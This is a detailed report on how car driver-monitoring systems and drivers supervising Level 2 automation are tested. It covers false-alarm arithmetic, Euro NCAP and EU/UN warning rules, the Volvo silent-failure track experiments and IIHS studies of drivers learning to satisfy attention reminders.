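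False alarms vary just as much. If the software wrongly sees closed eyes in 2% of an alert driver's frames, that makes 1,800 wrong frames an hour at 25 frames per second. They cause no alarms if they are scattered singly, because they look like blinks, but they cause 18 alarms an hour if they come in 4-second bursts when the driver squints into the sun.

Scoring by frame also gives long episodes too much weight. A system that detects one 60-second sleep episode and misses nine 2-second episodes has recognised 77% of the sleeping frames but only one episode in ten. For safety, the miss rate should be the share of episodes missed, and the false alarm rate should be the number of false alarms per hour. Frame scores are useful mainly for finding out why the software fails.

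### How testers establish the true state

Testers can measure an error rate only as accurately as they know what the driver was really doing. They have three main ways to find out.

The simplest method is to tell the driver what to do. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has a test driver look at the glovebox or close their eyes while instruments record the time, so the tester knows within a fraction of a second when the driver did so. But the driver is acting. A person pretending to sleep closes both eyes at once and holds the head straight, whereas a tired driver may first blink slowly, force the eyes open and let the head sink.

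To test whether the car detects real sleepiness, testers need tired people and a way to score how sleepy they are. They usually use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which drivers rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The EU's drowsiness rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), calls for a rating about every 5 minutes. The scale is cheap, but sleepy people may misjudge themselves and can't give a rating once they fall asleep. The rule also allows brain recordings and measurements of eyelid closure. According to Palao and colleagues, brain recordings are the most reliable way to identify a microsleep in the laboratory but are impractical in a car.

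The other method is to have people watch video of the driver. The EU rule allows this if at least three sleep experts rate the footage independently, and each has first rated a training video and come close enough to its known ratings. Human coders can also review ordinary, unscripted driving. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), which explains what evidence manufacturers should submit, has reviewers check whether each alert in natural driving was justified. This finds false alarms but not misses, because no one reviews the hours when the system gave no alert.

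### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the state it looks for is rare. Suppose drivers are unavailable 1% of the time, and a system catches 95% of those cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 checks:

| | Driver unavailable | Driver available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| System stays silent | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
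| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are right, or about one in three. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

> *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is how often drivers are unavailable, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% barely changes the result, which goes from 32% to 33%. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% raises it to 83%.

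However, if designers cut false alarms only by making the system less sensitive, it also misses more unavailable drivers. Suppose the system gives each driver a score, and the scores of available and unavailable drivers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Moving the alarm threshold to cut false alarms from 2% to 0.2% then lowers the share of unavailable drivers it detects from 95% to 79%, although four alarms in five are now right. Reducing both false alarms and missed drivers takes better sensors or software.

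The threshold for judging a driver unavailable should depend on what the car does next. An unnecessary chime is acceptable if the warnings wake sleeping drivers, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for an early warning and require much stronger evidence before the car stops.

### What frequent false alarms do

Drivers who get many false alarms have good reason to doubt the next warning. Some learn to ignore the sound, and others switch it off at the start of every trip. Either way, the warning fails when it matters, and the miss rate measured in the test no longer describes what happens in the car. Palao and colleagues treat a low false alarm rate as the main condition for drivers to accept such systems, and mention that yawning and squinting can trigger false alarms. They have little reason to exaggerate this problem, since co-author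 Mike Lenné works for Seeing Machines, which sells driver monitoring technology.

To reduce false alarms, designers may require longer eye closures, raise thresholds or wait for a second sign. Each of these changes makes the system slower to detect an unavailable driver or more likely to miss one.

The car can also respond less intrusively, by changing its own behaviour without telling the driver. Euro NCAP rewards cars that trigger a collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away, which gains about 7 metres at 130 km/h. If the monitor is wrong and the road is clear, the driver notices nothing. Euro NCAP also lets these cars suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. This is sensible for a driver who is steering, but earlier braking does not bring back the attention of someone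 who has stopped supervising a Level 2 system.

### Results by condition

Lighting, eyewear, posture and the driver's face can change the error rate. Low sun floods the camera with infrared light and leaves half the face in shadow. Face masks cover features that the software uses to estimate head position. Software trained on too few dark-skinned faces may locate their features less accurately. A driver who slumps or leans sideways may leave the camera's view.

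A drowsiness threshold that is the same for every driver can work badly for some of them because eye shape varies. Euro NCAP requires systems to work for drivers whose eyelids are 6 to 12 mm apart when alert. If the software treats any opening below 5 mm as a sign of drowsiness, a driver whose eyes normally open to 6 mm will get false alarms, because narrowing them by just over a millimetre is enough to set off the alarm. A driver whose eyes normally open to 12 mm will get late warnings, because they have to close their eyes by more than half first. Measuring each driver against their own normal opening largely solves this, provided the driver is alert while the system learns what is normal for them.

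An average can conceal such problems. Here are imaginary results for 1,000 sleep episodes:

| Condition | Episodes | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no sunglasses | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Night, no sunglasses | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Low sun, no sunglasses | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Low sun, sunglasses | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall miss rate is 5%, but someone who drives west every evening in sunglasses faces a 40% miss rate for the whole trip. The tester has to report the miss rate for low sun and sunglasses combined, because reporting each factor separately would hide this: the miss rate for all low-sun episodes is 19%.

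Euro NCAP's protocol requires the system to work for drivers from about 16 to 80 years old, from short women to tall men, with every skin tone on the standard six-type scale. It must also work for drivers with clear glasses, beards or face masks, and in light from 1 lux to 100,000 lux, roughly the range from a dark road to full sunshine. The protocol allows dark sunglasses, caps, a fringe over the eyes, heavy eyelash make-up or a hand on top of the wheel to stop the system from working, as long as the car tells the driver within 10 seconds. Sunglasses count as dark if they block the camera's infrared light, so some that look black may not affect it.

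Euro NCAP's duty to inform the driver applies when the monitoring system is "non-functional" or inactive. A system is non-functional only if the whole of it fails. If one part fails, for example if the system can still track the head but not the eyes, it is "degraded". Read literally, the rules don't require the car to tell a driver in sunglasses that it can no longer see their eyelids.

Euro NCAP's guidance suggests small samples for the detection tests, with two people for each pair of skin types and one for each band of eyelid opening. One person can't represent a group, since a failure might be due to their eyelashes or the way they sit. The guidance also suggests 43 test cases for each type of eyewear, light and face covering. If a system detects 34 of 43, or 79%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 89%, even if the cases were independent.

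Neither Euro NCAP nor the EU rules require manufacturers to publish their error rates by condition. Manufacturers give the evidence to Euro NCAP's secretariat or to the organisations that handle approval. Buyers and outside researchers therefore can't tell from these procedures whether a particular car works as well for a 75-year-old in glasses as for the engineer who tested it.

### What Euro NCAP tests

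Driver monitoring can earn 25 of the 30 points in Euro NCAP's driver engagement assessment (protocol version 1.2, July 2026). The monitoring system must be on at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to switch it off with a single button push. Manufacturers submit a dossier at least two months before testing, and a laboratory checks a sample of its claims.

In these spot checks, the driver watches the road for 4 seconds and then looks away or closes their eyes until the warning comes. Warnings about long glances and closed eyes may deviate from the required time by up to 0.2 seconds. Euro NCAP randomly chooses at least half of the places where the manufacturer claims the car can detect glances unrelated to driving, and tells the laboratory which ones before testing begins. The driver also wears one randomly chosen item, which may be a cap, a close-fitting hat, a face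 mask or dark sunglasses. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the tester grips the top of the wheel for at least 10 seconds to see whether the car reports that the camera's view is blocked.

This is a good check of whether the system does what its maker claims, and the random choices make it harder to prepare for. But it omits some of the hardest conditions, because tests take place in dry weather and never while driving towards or away from direct sun. Euro NCAP relies on the dossier for drowsiness, although it reserves the right to investigate.

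The dossier guidance includes target values for detection and false alarms:

| State | Detection rate | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One long glance away | 80% (60% for eye-only glances at mirrors or instruments) | 0.05 |
| Repeated short glances | 60% | 0.05 |
| Phone use | 60% | 0.05 |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 |

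Euro NCAP stresses that these values are indicative and not pass criteria, and they don't show how any car performs. A system that just met the target for sleep would miss six in ten sleep episodes. The values allow fewer false alerts as the car's response becomes more drastic, from one false drowsiness alert every two hours to one false unresponsive-driver alert every 1,000 hours.

When drivers rarely fall asleep, most sleep alarms can be false even at these low false-alarm rates. Suppose drivers fall asleep once in 2,000 hours of driving. In 10,000 hours, a system that exactly met the sleep targets would detect two of the five episodes and raise 50 false alarms, so only one sleep alarm in 26 would be correct. That is no reason to remove the warning, because a false alarm every 200 hours is hardly a nuisance. The system's weakness is that it would miss the other three episodes.

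Euro NCAP's guidance proposes trials of 60 to 200 hours of natural driving, which is too few to check the strictest targets. A manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours without a false unresponsive-driver alert to show with 95% confidence that such alerts occur less than once in 1,000 hours.

The guidance also averages detection rates across people and glance targets. A car could score 80% on head-turning glances by detecting four of the five targets every time and never detecting the fifth. The protocol requires a system to cover every location, and a spot check might reveal the missed target, but the reported average would not.

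A November 2024 draft from Euro NCAP (2024) tied points to detection rates. A system would have earned 85% of the points for sleep by detecting 40% of cases, and full points by detecting 50%. Version 1.2 requires manufacturers to report the rates but no longer contains those thresholds. This leaves the secretariat more room for judgement and makes it harder for the public to know what a full score means.

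### The EU and UN warning rules

EU law requires two kinds of warning, one of which is for distraction. The distraction rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and to all new cars since 7 July 2026. The car must warn a driver who has looked at a defined area for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. This area is mostly the part of the cabin more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, so it includes the lap and footwell but not the side windows.

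The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), sent to the Council of the EU in July 2023, sets out the test procedure. The test needs only one driver, who wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair unless the manufacturer allows them. The driver looks at up to 14 zones, such as each knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen, at both a lower and a higher driving speed. If the car doesn't warn in time, the tester may repeat that look twice, and the car fails only if its warning is late or missing both times.

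The repeats prevent a car from failing because the driver looked at the wrong spot, but they also make the test lenient. With 14 zones and two speeds, a system that misses one look in five at random would detect all 28 looks at the first attempt in only about one test in 500. With the repeats, it would pass 80% of the time. Repeats do not help a system that always misses the same zone. The manufacturer must separately show that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, but the annexes set no minimum detection rate for that evidence.

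The drowsiness rule does set a minimum detection rate. The car must warn drivers who reach level 8 on the Karolinska scale, where staying awake takes some effort. The system passes if it detects more than 40% of cases on average across participants, or 35% in open-road trials. It also passes if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the detection rate exceeds 20%. The European Commission justifies these low figures by saying that the technology is immature and that people become drowsy in different ways.

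The minimum sample is ten participants, each with at least one drowsy episode. If each has exactly one, a system passes by detecting five of the ten episodes. A system that detects only 30% of drowsy drivers in the long run would pass about 15% of such tests.

The rule requires only that the design avoid or minimise errors, and sets no numerical limit on false alarms. A device that chimed every 5 minutes would therefore pass the numerical test, although an approval authority could reject it on other grounds.

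Neither rule covers automated driving in much detail. The car may switch off its distraction warning when a Level 2 or Level 3 system is active, if that system has its own "appropriate" driver monitoring. The drowsiness rule requires the car to analyse signs such as steering and lane position, but the automation controls these when it is on. Palao and colleagues consider such indirect signs unreliable even in manual driving. The relevant requirements for automated driving are therefore those for the automation itself, such as the availability criteria in Regulation 157, which set no maximum miss rate.

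In March 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 182 on drowsiness and UN Regulation 183 on distraction. Each builds on its EU counterpart (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). Both are expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals*, 2026). Japan will require driver monitoring in new cars from September 2031 (The Japan Times, *New cars sold in Japan from September 2031 must have driver monitoring*, 2026).

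### Does a pass predict performance on the road?

A pass shows that the system recognised clear examples of a driver state, acted out by a cooperative driver in good light. The test is useful because a car that can't detect a driver staring at their knee won't detect subtler lapses either. But a pass is much weaker evidence that the system would detect a tired driver on a wet night.

Manufacturers know the test definitions in advance. A system tuned to warn after 3 seconds of closed eyes will do well in the sleep check, even if it performs poorly on drivers whose eyelids droop halfway. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that everyone knows the formula for five stars, and that from 2026 testers would vary the scenarios to see how sensitive cars are to changes. The representative was talking about driver assistance in general, but the same reasoning applies to driver monitoring.

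Euro NCAP also drives each car on public roads, where the tester notes unnecessary warnings, such as a distraction alert when the driver is looking ahead. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP may withhold the points. This drive identifies systems that annoy drivers, but a single tester who stays awake can't show how often a system misses real sleep. To measure that, coders would have to review a random sample of ordinary driving, including hours without alerts, and compare the miss rate with the scripted result in each condition. A large difference would mean that the scripted test can't be used to estimate how often the system misses sleep on the road.

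### How drivers fool monitors

Some drivers deliberately trick the sensors. A weight hung on the steering wheel can register on a torque sensor as a hand. In 2018 NHTSA told the seller of one such device for Tesla cars to stop selling it. Buckling the belt behind the driver's back defeats the buckle switch. Drivers can also cover the camera. The EU distraction rule requires a failure warning when the sensor measures no light at all, but a cover that lets some light through may not trigger it.

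Combining sensors makes cheating harder, because a weight on the steering wheel won't fool a camera that checks for blinking. It also matters what the car does when it can't monitor the driver. Euro NCAP accepts a notice that the monitor isn't working, so a driver in dark sunglasses can continue unmonitored. But Regulation 157 does not let a Level 3 car continue for long once it can no longer confirm that the driver is available.

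Drivers can also defeat a monitor unintentionally by glancing up at the right moments. In the San Antonio crash, brief looks at the road reset the distraction timer. A rule that adds up short glances away from the road is meant to prevent this. If a driver repeatedly looks away for 2.5 seconds and back for one, no single glance is long enough to trigger a warning, but after 13 seconds the driver has looked away for a total of 10.

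A system can miss a driver who repeatedly looks away, because looking back at the road resets its count of time spent looking away. Under Euro NCAP's 2023 protocol, a 2-second look back was enough to reset the count, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2 could spend 59% of the journey with their eyes off the road and never receive a warning. In the current version, the manufacturer declares the reset time, so a tester should include glance patterns just inside the declared limits and report how many the system detects.

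## Testing supervision when no warning comes

A supervising driver gets no takeover request, so takeover time cannot measure how well they supervise. Instead, testers make the automation fail without warning and watch whether the driver notices and steps in.

### What to measure instead of takeover time

The main measure is the intervention rate, the share of drivers who step in before a fixed point. That point should have a physical meaning, such as the last moment the driver can avoid an obstacle, or the moment a wheel crosses the lane marking. If a car is travelling at 70 km/h with a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes about 24 metres. The driver therefore has to brake within the first 36 metres, which the car covers in 1.9 seconds. A driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds has noticed the problem and responded, but too late, and counts as a failure.

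The second figure is the time from the first visible cue to the intervention, and it depends on which cue the tester counts as the first. In one track test, drivers could first see an obstacle 11 seconds before reaching it. The car in front then hid the obstacle, and moved aside when it was 3 seconds away. A driver who steered 1.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle did so 9.5 seconds after it first became visible and 1.5 seconds after the car moved aside. A report should give both times.

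Glances away from the road need two numbers, their total share of the drive and their length. Suppose two drivers each look away for 20% of the time, one in 1-second glances and the other in 5-second glances. If a hazard appears at a random moment, the chance that the driver is still looking away *r* seconds later is

> *p* × (*L* − *r*) / *L*

where *p* is the share of time spent looking away and *L* the length of each glance, as long as *L* is greater than *r*. Two seconds after the hazard appears, the second driver is still looking away in 12% of cases and the first never is.

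Testers can also record how drivers respond to attention reminders, the messages and sounds a car uses when its sensors suggest that the driver has stopped watching. The useful measures are how long each driver takes to respond and how often a reminder escalates.

These figures mean little without a count of unnecessary interventions. A driver who took over at every shadow would have a perfect intervention rate, but would soon stop using the system or stop reacting.

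### Why reliable automation makes supervision harder

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, including stepping in when the machine fails. The operators get less practice at the task, yet need more skill than before when something goes wrong. Similarly, drivers pay less attention to a better driving system and so become less able to correct it.

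People are also poor at watching for rare events. In a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues, cited by Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Over 40 minutes, drivers supervising Level 2 automation detected hazards about as well overall as those driving by hand. But their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on, and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless situations.

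A fully alert driver can also wait too long because they expect the car to act. An obstacle ahead grows in the driver's field of view as the car approaches, which psychologists call looming. People driving by hand brake when the looming becomes too strong, but they tolerate more of it when they believe the car will brake. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested this by making adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps its distance from the car in front, fail without warning. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

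### Staging a silent failure

In the standard design, each driver has a long, uneventful drive and then one failure that they have no reason to expect at that moment. The drive has to be long enough for the driver to settle into supervising, and the car has to perform well until the failure, because a system that wanders in its lane keeps the driver busy.

The best-documented example is a series of experiments led by Volvo Cars on the AstaZero test track near Gothenburg. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, following a robot-controlled car at a constant distance. A safety driver in the back seat drove the XC90 so that it behaved like very reliable automation, a method known as Wizard of Oz. A test leader, also in the back, watched the participant on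 a video screen, timed their glances, and triggered a reminder after long or repeated looks away.

After half an hour, the lead car swerved out of the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The XC90 neither braked nor gave a warning, so only the participant could prevent a collision.

This design yields only one result per driver, so researchers who want more data are tempted to repeat the failure. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers through eight automated simulator trials of under two minutes each. In each trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might cause collisions and that they had to intervene. The repeated trials suited the study's purpose of comparing two ways of sharing the steering, but after the first one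 the drivers knew to expect the motorcyclist.

Repeated failures test whether drivers can correct an error they expect. Only the first, unannounced failure resembles the error an owner faces after months without trouble. Pooling the first trial with later ones therefore overstates how well people supervise, much as practice shortens takeover times at Level 3.

A test can also make the failure too predictable by giving drivers a rule for when to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two Level 2 cars, neither of which issued a takeover prompt in any test, so it timed drivers from ordinary warnings instead. The two drivers were experienced and knew the procedure. If the car gave no warning and its automation stayed engaged, they were told to take over once a collision was 2 seconds away. Their times are weak evidence of how quickly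 an unsuspecting owner would act.

As in takeover trials, a comparison group that drives the same route by hand shows whether the scenario is simply too hard.

### Drivers who crashed while watching the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported the crash results of the Volvo experiments. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the rules required it, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

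All 76 drivers had received instruction, 16 through written information about the system's limits and their own role, and 60 through classroom training. The instructions gave examples of situations in which drivers would have to intervene, including objects in the lane.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
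| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Pipkorn and colleagues then used the video to find when each driver reacted. Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, half of those who met the rubbish bag showed some sign of surprise, such as stretching to see better, at least 6.5 seconds before reaching it, and half of those who met the car did so at least 8.5 seconds before. They steered much later. Half the low-trust drivers had begun to steer by 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and half the high-trust drivers only by 1.1 seconds. Most drivers noticed something odd and then watched to see what the car would do. Among those who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and nobody braked.

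According to an earlier analysis of the same drivers, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. About three-quarters of those who avoided the obstacle said they had not expected the automation to act or had been unsure.

The link between trust and crashing is striking, but researchers asked drivers about their trust after the event. Someone who has just driven into an inflatable car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the system. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat trust as associated with crashing, without claiming that it was the cause. Trust alone can't explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

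An analysis of those drivers' behaviour in the preceding half hour found three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring at the road ahead with unusually little scanning, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking too little was the most common, appearing in 70% of those who crashed. A single target for time with eyes on the road would miss the second pattern, because a driver who stares ahead scores very well on it.

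The researchers classify the obstacle as a declared limit of the system and reserve "silent failure" for a system that isn't working as intended. The two look identical to the driver because neither comes with a warning. The track had no other traffic, and participants knew they were in a study, so real drivers might be less attentive. But half an hour with a flawless car builds trust unusually well, while some systems on sale make enough small errors to discourage that trust.

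### Hands-free systems and city streets

Most early research on supervision used motorway-like conditions and hands-on systems. Carmakers are now extending hands-free driving and moving Level 2 into cities. A research report from the VDA, the German car industry association, warns that drivers may therefore look at the road less, take longer to put their hands back on the wheel, misuse the system more, and lose track of what their job is.

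Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* that drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered an average of 3.7 seconds after the failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted over the lane marking.

That seems to contradict the Volvo results, where a hands-on rule made no reliable difference to crashes or to when drivers steered. The type of failure probably explains the difference. When a car drifts, a driver with a hand on the wheel can feel and resist the movement almost at once. With an obstacle in the lane, there is nothing to feel, and drivers respond late because they are waiting for the car to brake. Pipkorn and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which a hands-on requirement helped drivers correct a lane drift.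 Testing a hands-free system therefore requires at least two staged failures, one of steering and one of braking, with different drivers for each.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 drivers travel through an urban area in the University of Leeds simulator at 30 mph, by hand and with hands-free Level 2 automation, by day and by night. In each drive, one pedestrian stepped out from the left, another stepped out from the right, and an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. Eye trackers showed that drivers spotted these hazards about equally early whether they were driving or supervising, but they acted later when supervising.

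| Hazard | Driving by hand | Hands-free Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

The times are averages relative to the moment when the situation became dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres during a one-second delay. In other events the pedestrian stopped at the kerb, and drivers were more likely to react as a precaution when driving by hand.

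Drivers in this experiment had reason to expect events, since one came about once a minute and the researchers had told them that the car could not detect hazards. The delay still appeared. Part of it may come from the instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible, because supervising drivers had to switch it off to slow down, while people driving by hand could just ease off the accelerator.

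Darkness made drivers slower to spot pedestrians on the left in the Leeds simulator, although it did not reliably delay their manoeuvres. It had a much stronger effect in another 2026 experiment, *From Awareness to Intent*, in which Wang, He and colleagues gave 48 drivers in Guangzhou six silent failures each on a simulated city route. Even after a practice failure had shown them what to expect, drivers failed to take over in about 15% of the events analysed. They failed more often at night, and when a parked vehicle or an advertising board hid the pedestrian at first. On average, drivers took over with 1.1 seconds to spare. The simulator paused as soon as they took over, so the experiment can't show whether that was enough time.

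The same researchers tried projecting information onto the windscreen to help drivers see the failure coming. One display outlined the objects the car had detected, so a missing outline around a pedestrian was a clue that the car had not seen them. This display improved drivers' ratings of their own understanding of the situation. A second display drew the car's planned path and mainly raised trust. The type of display had no reliable direct effect on whether drivers took over, although those who understood the situation better took over more often. Given the Volvo results, a display that raises trust without raising the intervention rate could do harm.

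*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, some of whom described narrowly avoiding crashes in city driving. One user had not seen an object in the road until their fiancé pointed it out, and said that the car would have hit it. Another had to grab the wheel and brake as the car headed for a building. These accounts give examples of what drivers have to catch, but they don't measure how often drivers miss it.

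Drivers' ratings of their own readiness cannot replace a test. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* reports that people in a simulator overestimated their awareness under automation and recognised hazards more slowly than when they drove themselves.

### How attention changes over weeks

A half-hour experiment can't show what happens once the novelty wears off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has followed drivers for longer. Describing its early work in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), it warned that familiarity could give drivers a false sense of security.

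IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two later studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers in three groups each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed and used electronic devices more often with the car's Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. Two of the groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the newest software and did a lot of motorway driving, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers changed both the software and the way they recruited people between groups, so they could not tell whether the newer software's reminders had helped.

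In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot system monitored attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

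Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Over the same period, video showed that drivers looked away more around each reminder, and more often did other things or had both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner once the alert stopped. They had learned how to satisfy the sensor while paying less attention, so the escalation rate alone would have wrongly suggested that they had become far more attentive.

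The sample was small, and one person caused 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot. Lockouts do not seem to be unique to this group, though. In an earlier IIHS survey, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that a system had at some point switched off and would not restart, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self driving*.

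A quick response to a reminder is evidence only that the driver noticed it. Testers can learn more from what the driver does in the next half minute, and a trial has to last weeks to show how that changes. Nudging the wheel is less likely to stop the reminders in cars with cameras, so the Tesla figures may not apply to them. Drivers could still learn to look up just often enough, as the driver in the San Antonio crash did, whether deliberately or not.

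### Does watching the road amount to supervising?

Carmakers that sell hands-free Level 2 systems, and the UN negotiators who endorsed the new hands-off rules, rely on the claim that a camera and escalating reminders will keep the driver engaged. ETSC replies that looking towards the road "does not guarantee cognitive readiness" and that eye tracking cannot show whether a driver is thinking about something else. It is particularly worried because the rules also let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation.

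The evidence supports the carmakers on one point, that reminders change where people look. They did so on the Volvo track, and IIHS concluded from the Tesla study that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour. This is useful, since a driver who is reading a message can't see an obstacle. Testers can also learn something about risk from gaze over a long period, because the drivers who crashed on the track had often looked at the road too little beforehand. But we can't tell how well gaze predicts crashes without knowing what share of the drivers who didn't crash had looked away just as much.

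ETSC is right on the central question. All but one of the drivers on the track had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, yet more than a quarter crashed. Drivers in Leeds saw hazards just as early when supervising, but reacted later. A system that measures gaze would have rated nearly all of them as attentive. ETSC's explanation, that drivers' minds are elsewhere, is less secure. Most of those who crashed in the Volvo test seem to have been following events but misjudging whether they or the car would respond. Even a camera that could detect daydreaming would not help with that.

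These experiments don't show that the whole arrangement is "a recipe for disaster", as ETSC describes it. Almost three-quarters of the drivers avoided the obstacle, which came into view about three seconds before impact. Whether a failure rate of about one in four is disastrous depends on how often such obstacles appear and how often the car's emergency braking deals with them. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that partial automation can improve safety, but he repeated the worry about distraction.

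Urging drivers to pay attention is the weakest remedy, since classroom training did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers can either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and needs the driver to share control.

Shared steering is one way to do the second. Cooperative systems let the driver make small corrections while lane centring stays on, and others switch off or resist. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, in which drivers with cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel. The survey relied on owners' accounts of their own behaviour, and people who like to steer may choose such cars. The Delft experiment with the motorcyclist also favours cooperative steering. Drivers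 there felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, and the more they fought it, the less they felt that the car understood them.

### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

Euro NCAP grades Level 2 motorway systems separately from its star ratings, under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). A system can earn up to 100 points for "assistance competence" and up to 100 for "safety backup", which covers blocked sensors, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance. It needs a total of 160 points for a grade of Very Good, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry.

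Assistance competence follows what Euro NCAP calls the balance principle. Testers score how well the car drives and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and only the lower score counts. A car that scores 95 for driving, 60 for engagement and 85 for backup gets a total of 145, which is Good. If the driving score counted instead of the engagement score, the total would be 180, which is Very Good. Making the car more capable therefore raises its total only if driver engagement keeps up, which is a sensible answer to Bainbridge's irony.

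| Part of the engagement score | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 25 | A name containing "assist", accurate advertising, a short guide and a clear handbook |
| System status | 25 | A constant display of what the car is controlling, and a signal when that changes |
| Driver monitoring | 25 | Detecting hands on the wheel, long and short distraction, and phone use, and responding |
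| Driving collaboration | 25 | Letting the driver steer around a pothole without a struggle or losing the assistance |

A name that includes "auto" or "pilot" earns no points, and a neutral name earns 5 of the 10 available. Choosing the name is an easy way to influence what drivers expect from the car. The steering test measures how much extra force the driver needs when lane centring is on. In the monitoring part, a steering-force sensor like the one in the 2020 Tesla earns no points for detecting hands.

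The monitoring rules for assisted driving are stricter than those for manual driving about monitor failures, but looser about long glances. If the monitor stops working, the car must switch the assistance off within 10 seconds, whereas in manual driving it only has to notify the driver. When conditions are easy, the car may take up to 4.5 seconds to warn about a long glance, instead of 3. Cars can earn four bonus points, within the same maximum score, if they lock the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after about three distractions in half an hour.

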